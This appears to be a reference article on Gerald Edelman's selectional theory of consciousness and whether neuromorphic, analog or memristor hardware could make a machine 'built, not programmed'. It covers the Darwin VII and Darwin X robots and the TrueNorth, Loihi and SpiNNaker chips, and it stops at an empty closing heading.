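# Neuromorphic and Analog Hardware as a Basis for Conscious Machines That Are Built, Not Programmed

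## What "built, not programmed" asks of a machine

Neuromorphic hardware is electronic hardware organised like a nervous system, with many simple artificial neurons that each have memory close by and signal to one another over adjustable connections. Some of it is digital and some is analog, meaning that it represents quantities with continuously varying voltages or currents instead of binary numbers. Such hardware bears on an old dispute about whether a machine could be conscious just by running the right program or would have to be a particular sort of physical thing. On the first view, the choice of chip affects little besides speed and power consumption, while on the second it could determine whether the machine is conscious.

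The American biologist Gerald Edelman (1929–2014) shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for his work on the structure of antibodies, then turned to the brain. He held that brains are not computers, but that people might one day build a conscious artifact. It would have to work as he thought brains do, by selection among varied circuits and not by executing instructions. "Built, not programmed" is shorthand for that requirement. *Bright air, brilliant fire* (Edelman, 1992) devotes a chapter to whether such an artifact could be built. In 2006 Edelman described a roadmap for building one to a working group in La Jolla, California. He seems never to have published it, but *Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (Krichmar, 2021) sets it out from notes taken at the meeting.

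### Selection in place of instruction

Edelman took the idea of selection from immunology. The body makes a large variety of antibodies before it meets a given microbe, and the few that happen to fit then multiply. The microbe supplies no instructions for making its antibody. In his theory of neuronal group selection, which he also called neural Darwinism, he proposed that brains come to recognise things in a similar way.

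The variety arises during development. *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (1 of 6)* (Fehlinger, 2000), a programmer's digest of Edelman's books with long quotations and page references, describes the process. Neighbouring neurons form neuronal groups of 50 to 10,000 cells, which connect more densely with each other than with cells outside. Genes constrain this process, but the genome holds too little information to specify every connection. Cells compete for partners and many die, up to 70 per cent in some regions, with chance playing a large part in which ones survive. Edelman calls the resulting population of varied groups, before experience selects among them, the primary repertoire, and it differs even between identical twins.

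Experience then changes the strength of the synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence each other. In a 2005 interview, *The theory of neural Darwinism*, Edelman compared this to putting a traffic policeman at every junction, who lets the traffic through fast, slowly or not at all. Circuits whose connections grow stronger become more likely to fire again in similar circumstances. Unlike organisms in Darwin's theory, these circuits do not reproduce, and Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said that he could find no worthwhile comparison between natural selection and the developing brain. His objection has some force against the name "neural Darwinism", but less against the two features that matter for a machine: the variants exist before the event that selects among them, and the system gets no instructions from the world about what to become.

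Selection of this kind depends on what Edelman called degeneracy, the ability of structurally different circuits to produce the same output. Degenerate circuits overlap without being identical, so together they can respond to stimuli nobody foresaw, whereas a spare copy of a circuit fails wherever the original does. In the interview, Edelman contrasted this with how engineers add error-correcting programs when a computer makes mistakes. He thought real nervous systems vary so much that the number of corrections would become impossibly large. In his theory, the variation doesn't need correcting because selection works on it.

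Value systems provide the bias that selection also needs to favour some circuits over others. In vertebrates, these systems include small clusters of brainstem cells whose fibres spread to most of the brain. When something painful, pleasant or novel happens, the cells release chemicals that alter current activity and influence which synapses will change. The chemicals signal that an event matters without identifying it. Evolution has set the basic values, and what an animal learns to categorise under them depends on its own history.

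Edelman thought reentry was the hardest part of his theory. A computer keeps its operations in order with a clock and a program. If the brain has neither, something else must coordinate its dozens of separate maps, the areas that each deal with one aspect of sensation or movement. *Reentry* (Edelman and Gally, 2013) describes this process as a continuing two-way exchange of signals along reciprocal fibres that join brain areas. *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (2 of 6)* (Fehlinger, 2000) explains the simplest case, which has two maps. One receives signals from the eyes and the other from touch, and neither receives a description of the object. Signals pass back and forth over many parallel fibres. Synapses strengthen between groups of neurons that are active in both maps at about the same time, so the maps' activity comes to match. No supervising area has to compare the results.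 In one of Edelman's computer simulations, a system of this type bound colour to shape without a higher-order controller, and moved a camera to follow a red cross among other moving shapes, a red square and a green cross.

Critics doubted that reentry was anything new. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it feedback under another name, and Crick warned that it is difficult to find a pathway in the brain that is *not* reentrant; Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)*, collects both objections. Edelman replied that feedback in the engineer's sense runs along a single path and has the fixed job of correcting an error, while reentry runs along many reciprocal paths whose function nobody has specified in advance. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* also objects that the concept is too abstract to map onto experimental results and that nobody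 has observed the processes behind it, but Edelman and Gally consider the evidence ample. Crick's remark implies that looped wiring is everywhere in the brain, so the disagreement is over what the loops do. If any loop counts as reentry, a machine can meet the requirement trivially, so a useful test has to require more than a loop.

In *A theory of consciousness*, Edelman built his account from these same parts. He traced consciousness to an expansion of the circuits between the thalamus and the cortex around 250 million years ago. The expansion allowed reentry between areas that categorise what an animal is perceiving and areas that hold memories shaped by value. An animal with these connections can make an enormous number of discriminations. This is primary consciousness, the awareness of a present scene, and Edelman thought most mammals probably have it. Higher-order consciousness, which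 includes a concept of the self with a past and a future, came later, and its full form needs language.

Edelman and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi later described the process behind conscious experience as a dynamic core, a shifting cluster of neuronal groups that interact far more strongly with each other than with the rest of the brain. The core has to be integrated, so that its parts affect the whole within a few hundred milliseconds, and differentiated, so that it can enter a vast number of distinct states. Edelman and Tononi defined mathematical measures of both properties. Integration alone is not enough. In an epileptic seizure, neurons all over the cortex fire together, but the number of available states collapses and the patient loses consciousness. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* ties the core back to selection by also requiring that its activity patterns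 emerge in less than a second from a very large repertoire.

### Noetic devices and Turing machines

Edelman and his colleagues built artifacts to test the theory. In *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (p. 192, quoted in Fehlinger 2000, *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (3 of 6)*), he called them "noetic" devices, from the Greek for "to perceive", to distinguish them from cybernetic devices, which adapt within a fixed design, and from robots under programmed control. Noetic devices act on their environment by selection and use value to guide how they form categories.

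Edelman's example was Darwin III, a simulated creature with a movable eye and a four-jointed arm, which lived in a simulated world of randomly moving shapes. According to Clancey's review *The Biology of Consciousness* (1993), it had 50 maps, 50,000 cells and more than 620,000 synaptic junctions. Its designers gave it low-level values instead of programming it to track objects. One value amounted to "seeing is better than not seeing". When the visual networks became active, synapses that had been active shortly before became more likely to change. With experience, the eye came to follow moving objects. No two versions behaved identically, but versions with similar values converged on similar categories. When the designers removed the values, the convergence disappeared. This is good evidence that the values shaped the categories the simulation formed, but it is not evidence of consciousness,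 and Edelman did not claim it was.

*Bright Air* (p. 190) also gives a four-step recipe for simulations like this. The experimenter simulates an animal that contains a generator of diversity, and independently simulates a world in which unpredictable things can happen, or uses the real one. The experimenter then lets the two interact, with no prior transfer of information, and observes what happens.

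In *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007), Edelman drew the same contrast for later machines, including the robots Darwin VII and Darwin X. He held that they differ fundamentally from robots that follow explicit programmed instructions because they learn by selection from a repertoire of simulated circuits. He and Tononi had already generalized the contrast in *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000), where they conjectured (p. 214) that among organisms and any artifacts people may someday build there are "only two fundamental kinds -- Turing machines and selectional systems". A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a fixed table of rules. A selectional system adapts by strengthening some of the many variant circuits it already has. They considered selection biologically more fundamental because it came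 first in evolution and eventually produced the brains that invented logic. They added that the discovery of a third way would be a momentous event in philosophy.

Darwin III, however, appears to belong to both kinds. It ran on a computer, and a computer does what a Turing machine does. Edelman answered this in *The Remembered Present* (1989, p. 58), where he wrote that a program specifies how the computer simulates the neuronal units but that "the actual function of these units is not itself programmed". On this view, the computer works by instruction and the simulated nervous system works by selection. The position is coherent, but it makes the classification depend on which level one considers, and the conjecture about two fundamental kinds of system does not specify which level decides.

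The boundary between built and programmed is also less sharp than Edelman implies. Fehlinger points out that designers choose a simulated creature's values, its body and the size of its repertoires. A value such as "more light is better" leaves nearly everything to selection, while "striped blocks are food" would come close to programming the category directly. A value becomes an instruction somewhere between these two, and Fehlinger thinks we can find out where only by building such systems and observing them.

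### Where Edelman's statements pull apart

Edelman's writing on artifacts does not settle whether a simulation would be enough for consciousness. The most permissive passage is in *Bright Air* (pp. 193–194), quoted by Fehlinger (2000). Edelman saw no reason in principle why one could not "by selective principles" simulate a brain with primary consciousness, "provided that the simulation has the appropriate parts". The obstacles he then listed were all practical: nobody had yet simulated a brain system capable of concepts; the machine would need several senses, sophisticated limbs and a great many simulated neurons; and the supercomputers of the day might not be powerful enough. But a simulation of a conscious brain is not obviously conscious itself, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. The passage comes from a chapter on constructing a conscious artifact, which suggests Edelman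 meant that the simulation would be conscious, but his wording leaves this open.

A few pages earlier (p. 191), Edelman refused to call his own simulated artifacts computers. Clancey, partly paraphrasing, reports his view that it is not meaningful to describe such an artifact "as a whole as a computer (or Turing machine)". Clancey thought this silly, since a supercomputer ran the creature in question, and accused Edelman of confusing computers in general with one style of programming them. The words "as a whole" offer some defence, because they fit the position of *The Remembered Present* that a computer may be a component of a system whose overall behaviour no program specifies. Edelman told the science writer John Horgan much the same about the robot Darwin IV, saying that it was not a computer if computers are by definition driven by algorithms. Horgan was unpersuaded, and remarked that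 neural networks in general avoid specific instructions.

The strongest passage on the other side is in *The Remembered Present* (pp. 32–33), where Edelman asked whether conscious artifacts must be made of carbon chemistry. He answered provisionally that "we cannot completely dismiss a particular material basis for consciousness", rejecting the functionalist view that only the organisation of mental processes matters and not what carries them out. He expected "severe (but not unique) constraints on the design of any artifact" that was to acquire conscious behaviour. He reasoned that brain function depends on the chemistry of synapses and on an intricate anatomy that varies by chance, and that consciousness is a process that depends on a very unusual physical form.

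Edelman did not simply relax his position between 1989 and 1992. In *Bright Air* itself (p. 195), he wrote that "the close imitation of uniquely biological structures will be required". Clancey takes this to mean that engineers must understand mechanisms that now exist only in living things, and notes that Edelman did not require artifacts to be made of organic molecules. In 2007, however, Edelman called a conscious artifact a "far-off goal" of a research programme whose devices all had brains simulated in computers.

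### Three readings

These passages support three readings of "built, not programmed," which differ in how much a machine would need to have in common with the brain.

On the *organisational reading*, a selectional organisation is enough, whatever hardware runs it. A simulated repertoire with simulated reentry and value would qualify, given sufficient scale and a suitable body. The passage on simulating a brain "by selective principles" supports this reading most directly. Edelman's refusal to call the artifacts computers also supports it, because the systems he was describing did run on computers. If they already counted as something other than computers, they cannot have needed a special chip to qualify.

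On the *physical reading*, variation, selection and reentry must be physical processes in the device itself. A number that represents the strength of a synapse would not be enough; something in the machine would have to be stronger or weaker. In *The Remembered Present*, Edelman expects severe constraints and stresses variable anatomy and physical form, which supports this reading. The two-kinds conjecture supports it only if a thing's physical operations determine which kind it belongs to. On that assumption, a digital computer that simulates selection would still be a Turing machine. Edelman and Tononi do not state the assumption, and Edelman's remarks about Darwin III and Darwin IV count against it.

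The *material reading* adds that the device must share particular material properties of nervous tissue. Its best support is the refusal to dismiss a material basis, together with the mention of synaptic chemistry. The sentence about imitating biological structures also gives it some support, unless Clancey is right about what that sentence means. *Bright Air* (pp. 122–123) also speculates that cold-blooded animals may have little or no primary consciousness because their value systems lack a stable enough biochemical environment, but some other material might provide that stability. The phrase "not unique" counts against any version of the reading that allows only one material.

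The organisational reading has the most explicit textual support. The physical reading is more of an inference, but it is the one on which neuromorphic and analog hardware would make a fundamental difference.

### The kinds of hardware

The engineer Carver Mead, of the California Institute of Technology, coined the word "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s for electronic circuits that imitate the organisation of nervous systems. When the voltage on a transistor's control terminal is below a certain threshold, the transistor passes a tiny current that grows exponentially with that voltage, much as the flow of charge through a nerve membrane can depend on the voltage across it. Digital designers avoid this range and treat the transistor as a switch, but Mead proposed using the transistor's exponential behaviour to compute. "Neuromorphic" is now also used for purely digital chips with a brain-like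 layout, so a chip described this way is not necessarily analog.

Most of these chips communicate by spikes. In a nerve cell a spike is a brief electrical pulse, about a thousandth of a second long, which the cell either produces in full or does not produce. What varies is which cells fire and when. A common simplified model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, follows a single voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

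Here I(t) is the incoming current, R is the membrane resistance, and τ sets how fast the voltage V leaks back towards its resting value V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops to a reset value.

A digital spiking chip stores V as a binary number and updates it in steps. At each step, circuits subtract a leak, add the weights of the synapses that have just received spikes, and compare the total with the threshold. The chip's layout differs from an ordinary processor's, with many small cores that work in parallel, each with its own memory, and exchange little besides spikes. But the neuron within each core is still a calculation. Two cores that hold the same numbers and receive the same input will give the same output, and any variety among the neurons was introduced by a person or a random number generator.

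In a mixed-signal chip the neuron is an analog circuit. A capacitor holds a charge that leaks away through a transistor, and the capacitor's voltage is V. The circuit approximately obeys the equation above in continuous time, so nothing has to compute the solution. The spikes travel digitally, usually as short messages with the address of the neuron that fired, and many designs also store synaptic strengths as small binary numbers. No two manufactured transistors are exactly alike, so neurons of the same design differ in threshold, leak and speed. Engineers call this device mismatch and normally try to calibrate it away. In light of Edelman's theory the mismatch looks more interesting, because it is variation that nobody specified.

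A memristor is a two-terminal component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Leon Chua, a circuit theorist at Berkeley, proposed it on mathematical grounds in 1971. In his ideal version, the voltage v and current i obey v = M(q)·i, where q is the total charge that has flowed so far and M is the resistance, which changes with q. A group at Hewlett-Packard announced a working device in 2008, a thin film of titanium dioxide in which the movement of charged defects alters the resistance. Researchers dispute whether real devices match Chua's ideal, but memristors appeal to neuromorphic engineers either way, because a memristor can act as a synapse whose strength is a state of the material rather than an entry in a memory. Memristors also vary from device to device, and the same device varies from one use to the next.

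### Five tests

A machine can be selectional in some respects and programmed in others, so each piece of hardware needs the following five tests rather than a single verdict. The tests are this reference's reconstruction of what Edelman's theory requires. He did not list them himself, and tests 2 and 5 go beyond anything he states.

1. *Did the wiring and connection strengths come from a specification or from selection?* This is the centre of the theory. Edelman allowed designers to supply values but ruled out external criteria for the categories themselves. The wiring and the strengths need separate answers, since a machine may have a wiring plan that an engineer drew and strengths that experience selected.

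2. *Is the variation between units physical, or numbers written in?* Edelman observed that in computers small physical deviations "are ignored by agreement and design", and he contrasted this with the brain. Yet for his own simulations he accepted a pseudo-random number generator, which is itself an algorithm. For anyone who wanted true randomness he suggested connecting a radioactive source to the computer. That reads like advice about fidelity, and it gives no hint that written-in variation would disqualify a system.

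3. *Does reentrant signalling run in parallel and in continuous time?* Edelman denied that brains work by "logic and a clock", and Edelman and Gally define reentry as an ongoing exchange. A conventional simulation computes one map's effect on another, stores the result, and moves to the next step. The requirement of parallel, continuous signalling also keeps the test from passing every circuit that contains a loop.

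4. *Do value signals change connections on the device during behaviour?* In an animal they do so while it acts, and its actions alter what it senses next. A chip that receives finished connection strengths from a computer elsewhere, and then only applies them, fails this test however brain-like its neurons may be.

5. *Can the learned state be copied to another device without loss?* Edelman wrote that the brain, unlike a computer, has "no replicative memory". He meant that remembering reconstructs a past response and does not retrieve an exact record. Copying from one machine to another is a further matter. It is worth asking about because a state that depends on the quirks of particular components would not work in quite the same way on different ones.

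The answers that count towards "built" are selection, physical, yes, yes and no. How much each one matters depends on the reading:

| Test | Organisational reading | Physical reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection | Required | Required |
| 2. Physical variation | Written-in numbers will do | Required |
| 3. Parallel, continuous reentry | A step-by-step simulation will do | Required |
| 4. Value-driven change | Required, though a computer elsewhere may hold the connections | Required in the device itself |
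| 5. No lossless copy | Irrelevant | A likely symptom, not a requirement |

The table has no column for the material reading because none of the five tests checks for it. A device of silicon or metal could count as "built" on all five and still lack whatever property of nervous tissue turns out to matter, if any does.

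## Darwin VII and Darwin X: selectional robots run on ordinary computers

Edelman's group at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego built a series of robots with a selectional organisation, using only conventional hardware. Edelman called them brain-based devices, because a simulated nervous system modelled on vertebrate anatomy directs each robot. They are a useful control for the machines in later sections, because any property they share with a neuromorphic chip cannot depend on the chip.

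### Darwin VII and the taste of blocks

Darwin VII is a wheeled base 16 inches across, with a camera, two microphones and a gripper. Its nervous system has about 20,000 neuronal units and 450,000 connections, all simulated on a cluster of up to twelve Pentium IV computers that exchange signals with the robot by radio. According to the supplement to Edelman's 2007 paper, each unit represents the average activity of about 100 real neurons over about 200 milliseconds, and one cycle of the simulation also takes about 200 milliseconds. In each cycle, the computers read the sensors, calculate the new activity of all the units, adjust the connections that can change, and send motor commands.

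Darwin VII moved around a black-walled pen among small metal blocks. Striped blocks conducted electricity well, which counted as a good taste, and blocks with blobs conducted it poorly, which counted as a bad one. The robot's built-in behaviours were to move forward, back away from walls, and grip and taste any block that entered its gripper. Through fixed connections, a good taste activated a motor area for approach and a bad taste activated another for withdrawal. Connections from the higher visual area to these motor areas could change, but at first they were too weak to trigger movement.

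Tasting a block also activated the value system, a small area that sent signals diffusely to the visual, auditory and motor areas. Its activity raised a factor V in the rule for changing connections, which has this form:

Δc = V × [ηA − ε(c − c₀)]

Here c is the strength of a connection, c₀ is its initial strength, and η and ε are constants. A depends on the activity of the two units the connection joins. It is positive when the receiving unit is strongly active and negative when that unit is weakly active. The last term pulls the connection back towards its initial strength. The simulation delays the effect of a taste on V and spreads it over nine cycles, or just under two seconds. When the robot tasted a striped block, units that responded to stripes were active at about the same time as the approach area, so the connections between them grew stronger.

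At first Darwin VII picked up both kinds of block equally often. After about ten encounters with each kind, it responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. It now responded to the sight of a block before tasting it, gripping the striped blocks and backing away from the ones with blobs. The blocks also emitted tones, which the robot learned to use as cues.

Edelman described this as categorisation without prior instruction, which is true of the link between pattern and taste but less true of the patterns themselves. The designers had given the first visual area filters for horizontal lines, vertical lines and blobs, which are exactly the features that distinguish the blocks. Animals' visual systems also have cells that respond to lines, so the filters were reasonable to include, but they made the problem that selection had to solve fairly easy.

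The team trained seven Darwin VII "subjects", which had the same large-scale anatomy but differed in their detailed circuitry and histories. Krichmar (2002), in *Machine Psychology*, reported that the subjects came to categorise objects in similar ways, while the changes in their connections differed greatly between subjects. Edelman's theory predicts this pattern.

### Darwin X and the hidden platform

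Darwin VII's memory did not record sequences of events. For Darwin X, the team added a model of the hippocampus. People need this brain structure to form new memories of events, and rats need it to find their way to a remembered goal. The simulation had 50 neural areas, 90,000 neuronal units and 1.4 million connections.

The task was a dry version of the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims in milky water until it finds a platform hidden below the surface. Darwin X explored an enclosure of 16 by 14 feet with strips of coloured paper on the walls. The "platform" was a circle of black paper that the robot's camera could not detect. An infrared sensor responded only when the robot reached the circle, and then activated the value system, which strengthened connections. Bumping into a wall also activated the value system, but weakened connections.

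Between these events, learning followed changes in the activity S of the value system:

TD = S(t) − S(t − τ)

The interval τ is 13 cycles. On the platform, a reward of 1 replaces S(t). A positive TD strengthens the connections that led to the robot's recent choices, and a negative TD weakens them. With experience, the simulated hippocampus could itself activate the value system, so the robot could tell a promising direction from a poor one without the platform's signal.

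Nine subjects completed 16 trials each. The median time to find the platform fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 seconds in the last four. After eight to ten runs, Darwin X generally went straight to the platform from any starting point. When the experimenters removed the platform, the robot searched mostly where it had been, as a trained rat does. Units in the simulated hippocampus also came to respond to particular places in the enclosure. *Design Principles and Constraints Underlying the Construction of Brain-Based Devices* (Krichmar and Edelman, 2008) compares these units to the place-sensitive neurons of rodents.

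Because the computers recorded every unit, the team could work backwards from the robot's behaviour, a method they called backtracing. They chose a unit that sent signals to the motor system and a moment when it was active, then identified the units whose signals had caused that activity, the units that had caused those to fire, and so on. They found a very large number of different paths that led to the firing of a single unit. Edelman took this as evidence of degeneracy, and suggested that degeneracy may also be common in the nervous systems of living animals. The inference is reasonable, though a count of paths does not show that each path could have made the unit fire on its own. The similar behaviour of subjects with different circuitry is more direct evidence, because each subject's circuitry produced the behaviour without the others.

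### The five tests

Specification and selection both shaped these nervous systems. The designers laid out the areas and main pathways from known anatomy, and in Darwin X they tuned and fixed the strengths of the sensory pathways. The software then set up the detailed circuitry at random, and experience changed the adjustable connections. The random circuitry is a much simplified primary repertoire, with random numbers in place of the competition and cell death of a developing brain. Edelman's description of the process as selectional depends on this varied population of circuits rather than on the learning rule that acts on it. Darwin X uses a temporal-difference rule, which is common throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, and few engineers who use the rule would call what it does selection among pre-existing circuits.

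All seven subjects of the Darwin VII experiment used the same physical robot, as did all nine subjects of the Darwin X experiment. The subjects in each experiment differed only in the numbers stored in the software and in the experience that changed those numbers.

The simulations have reentrant wiring, but they run in discrete cycles rather than continuous time. Darwin X has two-way links within its hippocampus and return pathways from there to the simulated cortex. The units in Darwin VII and Darwin X represent only average firing rates. *United States Patent 7519452* describes a related device, with reentrant connections among its simulated areas, whose units also represent the relative timing of a group's activity. In the Darwin simulations, a signal takes one cycle to affect the next area and another to affect the area it came from, so a single exchange lasts about 400 milliseconds.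 Edelman and Tononi's dynamic core has to integrate its activity within a few hundred milliseconds, which is enough time for about one exchange. The computers also imposed a slower rhythm than the brain's. The theta rhythm, a wave of activity in the hippocampus, occurs several times a second in a rat, but one wave in Darwin X took 13 cycles, or about two and a half seconds.

Value signals change the connections while the robots behave, and the robots' movements determine what they sense next. The robots do best on this test. They pass it on the organisational reading, which allows the connections to be in a computer across the room. They fail on the physical reading, and moving the computers into the robots would not help, because each connection would still be a number in memory.

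The learned state can be copied without loss. Loading the stored numbers into a second cluster would produce the same nervous system, although a second robot's camera and wheels might behave slightly differently. The designers did something close to this with Darwin VII when they based the strengths of its object-tracking connections on learning experiments in an earlier study and kept them fixed.

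Darwin VII and Darwin X therefore meet much of what the organisational reading requires, but none of the requirements that the physical reading adds. The organisational reading also requires far greater scale and a richer anatomy, so they do not qualify as conscious even on that reading.

### Clancey's objection

The dispute over whether such a machine is a computer began with an earlier robot. *Synthetic Neural Modeling Applied to a Real-World Artifact* describes Darwin IV, which had a mobile body called NOMAD and a simulated nervous system linked to it by telemetry. The simulation ran on an N-cube supercomputer. Clancey was referring to NOMAD when he called Edelman's denial silly. He argued that Edelman's systems are distinguished by their architecture, and that it doesn't matter whether a computer is involved.

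Clancey also suggested that Edelman should have said that some capabilities may be practically impossible on particular hardware. This is a much weaker claim than that a computer is the wrong kind of thing. It would give engineers a reason to build special circuits if ordinary ones were too slow or too small, but the only advantage of the special circuits would be better performance.

In *Brain based device*, an interview recorded in July 2005, Edelman explained that his group simulated a brain in the computer and had that brain control the device. "We never cheat," he said, meaning that they wrote no algorithms to control the device's behaviour. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the supplement to his 2007 paper sets out the algorithms behind both robots, including a fixed routine by which Darwin X stops, looks in three directions and chooses a heading.

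Edelman had already given the more careful reply in *The Remembered Present*, that the program describes neurons and not the task. For these robots, that means no line of the program links stripes to a good taste or gives the platform's location. The best evidence comes from reversal learning, in which the experimenters swapped the tastes of the two patterns and the robot had to learn again. The same program can therefore support opposite behaviours, depending on what happens to the robot.

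This answers the objection that Darwin VII merely followed instructions for sorting blocks, but not the objection from Clancey, who accepted that the architecture was different and denied only that this made the machine something other than a computer. As Horgan's remark about neural networks suggests, the reply also applies more widely than Edelman would have wanted, because a program that trains an ordinary neural network to recognise cats contains no description of a cat either. To distinguish his robots from such networks, Edelman would have to appeal to their varied repertoires, value systems and reentry, all of which are features of a simulation in these robots.

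Edelman's group later built a robot soccer player on a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, for a 2005 championship. A neural simulation in an on-board computer guided its behaviour, while conventional programs handled some of its reflexes. It won all five games against a Carnegie Mellon team whose Segway used standard artificial intelligence. Edelman called this kind of machine a hybrid of brain-based and programmed principles. Both parts were software, so he was not distinguishing between kinds of hardware.

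### The hardware Edelman asked for

None of the ten steps in Edelman's 2006 roadmap to a conscious machine requires special computing hardware. Krichmar (2021), in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, listed the steps from his notes: reentrant architecture, a thalamo-cortical system, value systems, phenotype, motor control, generalisation in learning and memory, communication, thought, language and "kindergarten". The phenotype step does have physical requirements, but they concern the robot's body, which was to be compliant and able to sense its own position. Two side notes read "Computer Power" and "Minimum Neurons Necessary". Krichmar treats the first as a practical limit and is unsure what the second meant. His notes cover a single meeting, so the absence of a hardware requirement only suggests that Edelman thought special circuits were unnecessary, but it fits what he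 published the following year.

In the 2007 paper, Edelman wrote that small, very powerful computers on board each robot would greatly improve brain-based devices. He was asking for faster, more compact versions of the computers he already had, and did not mention a different kind of circuit. His group had already begun to do this. Krichmar and Edelman describe another Segway robot, which used a model of the cerebellum, a brain region involved in coordinating movement, to learn to steer between traffic cones. It carried six compact personal computers, which updated nearly 28,000 neuronal units and 1.6 million connections in about 40 milliseconds, a fifth of the time Darwin X needed for a cycle.

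Krichmar and Edelman did insist that an intelligent machine have a physical body and act in a real environment. They argued that a simulated world can introduce unintended biases, because someone has to define the shape of every object in it. They also argued that a real world is rich and noisy in ways that are hard to simulate, and that it supplies this complexity without any work from the modeller. A similar argument could be made for a physical nervous system, where device mismatch would supply variety without extra effort. Krichmar and Edelman did not make that argument, and the first of their design principles calls for a simulated brain.

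## TrueNorth and Loihi: digital spiking chips

Darwin VII's neurons were numbers that a cluster of general-purpose computers updated in turn. A digital spiking chip also stores each neuron's state as a number, but updates it with circuits laid out as neurons and synapses. The best-known examples are IBM's TrueNorth, unveiled in 2014, and Intel's Loihi, which followed in 2017. The University of Manchester's SpiNNaker is a borderline case, because it runs ordinary neuron software on a very large number of small processors.

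### One tick of a TrueNorth core

TrueNorth has 4,096 cores that work in parallel. Each core has 256 input lines, which IBM calls axons, and 256 neurons. The axons and neurons meet in a 256-by-256 grid, and each crossing stores one bit, which is 1 if that axon connects to that neuron and 0 if it does not.

A slow clock sends every core a tick 1,000 times a second. *Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) describes how the core then goes through its axons one at a time. If an axon has a spike due, every neuron with a 1 where it crosses that axon adds a weight to its potential. The weight depends on the type of axon, so some axons can excite a neuron and others inhibit it. After the last axon, each neuron applies a leak, then fires and resets if its potential is above a threshold.

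The spike leaves as a small data packet addressed to one axon, on the same core or any other. That axon holds the spike in a buffer until a later tick.

In symbols, one tick changes a neuron's potential from V to V′, both whole numbers:

V′ = V + Σ aᵢbᵢwᵢ − λ

Here aᵢ is 1 if axon i has a spike due and 0 otherwise, bᵢ is the bit at the crossing, wᵢ is the neuron's weight for that type of axon, and λ is the leak.

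A neuron's behavior on the chip can be calculated exactly by hand. For example, a neuron might have a potential of 12, a threshold of 18 and a leak of 1, with excitatory spikes adding 6 and inhibitory ones subtracting 4. Four axons have spikes due at this tick. Two connected excitatory axons add 12 in total, and one connected inhibitory axon subtracts 4. The fourth is excitatory but has a 0 at its crossing with the neuron, so it adds nothing. The new potential is 12 + 12 − 4 − 1 = 19, which exceeds the threshold, so the neuron sends a spike and resets to 0. If one excitatory spike arrives at the next tick, the potential becomes 0 + 6 − 1 = 5 and the neuron does not spike.

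*Cognitive computing building block*, IBM's description of the neuron, reports that the real circuit also has four leak modes and can add randomness to its input, state and output, all with 1,272 logic gates. The randomness is reproducible because it comes from a pseudo-random number generator whose starting value the user can set.

### Learning with a reward signal

TrueNorth does not learn. It applies the weights and connections loaded into it, and nothing in this cycle changes them. Dharmendra Modha, who led the project at IBM, mentioned on-chip learning on the day of the launch only as something he envisioned for a later generation (*One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, Modha 2014).

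Intel built learning into Loihi from the start. Each of its 128 cores can keep traces, which are running numbers that jump when a neuron fires and then decay, so that they record how recently it fired. A programmer writes a learning rule as a sum of products of these traces and other local quantities. One of the quantities can be a reward trace, which rises when a special reward message arrives. A simple rule of this kind has two parts:

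Δe = x·s_post − y·s_pre

Δw = r·e

Each synapse has its own tag, e. The traces x and y record recent firing by the sending and receiving neurons, and s_pre and s_post are 1 at the moment the corresponding neuron fires. The tag therefore grows when the receiving neuron fires soon after the sending one, and shrinks when the order is reversed. The weight w changes only when the reward r is not zero. If a reward of 2 arrives when one synapse has a tag of 3 and another has a tag of 0, the first synapse's weight rises by 6 and the second's stays the same.

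This has much the same function as the value factor in Darwin VII's learning rule. Loihi 2, which Intel introduced in 2021, also lets designers send separate signals to particular neurons. That is useful to engineers, but the original Loihi's broadcast of one signal to many synapses is closer to Edelman's value systems.

Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023) reported in *Neuromorphic Computing* that Loihi 2 has up to a million neurons on a chip. Their overview also mistakenly describes Loihi as combining analog and digital signals, when both generations are digital.

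A neuron on SpiNNaker is a program. Each chip has 18 small ARM processors, of the family used in mobile phones, and each processor updates a group of neurons, usually once a millisecond. A network built for short packets carries the spikes. The learning rule is also software, so it can be almost any rule, and in 2018 the Manchester group added one in which a dopamine-like signal changes the synapses. The neurons in Darwin VII are programs too, but SpiNNaker has far more processors, with better connections between them.

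### The largest machines

Intel installed Hala Point, its largest neuromorphic system, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in 2024. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel describes it as a research prototype. SpiNNaker2, which Manchester developed with the Technical University of Dresden, has 152 processors on each chip. In 2025 Sandia received a SpiNNaker2 machine that can simulate roughly 175 million neurons. That year the Dresden company SpiNNcloud announced another for Leipzig University, with more than 650,000 processors and a stated capacity of at least 10.5 billion neurons.

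Zhejiang University in China makes a series of chips called Darwin, unrelated to Edelman's Darwin robots. In August 2025 it presented a computer with 960 Darwin3 chips and more than two billion neurons. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more compact machine, with 64 Darwin3 chips on a single 300-millimetre silicon wafer. It has 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses and uses about 100 watts. The team simulated whole zebrafish and mouse brains on it. The simulations preserved the connectivity of the zebrafish brain well (rank correlation 0.896) and that of the mouse brain less well (0.645).

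Zhu and colleagues estimate that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and a million billion synapses, so even the two-billion-neuron machine has only about 2 per cent as many neurons. Size alone does not bring a machine closer to Edelman's requirement, because an engineer who copies the wiring of a mouse brain onto a wafer is still following a specification, even if it came from nature. Hunter, Shuvo and Roy noted in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control* (2026) that neuromorphic hardware was still difficult for most people to obtain.

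### A chip that matches its simulator

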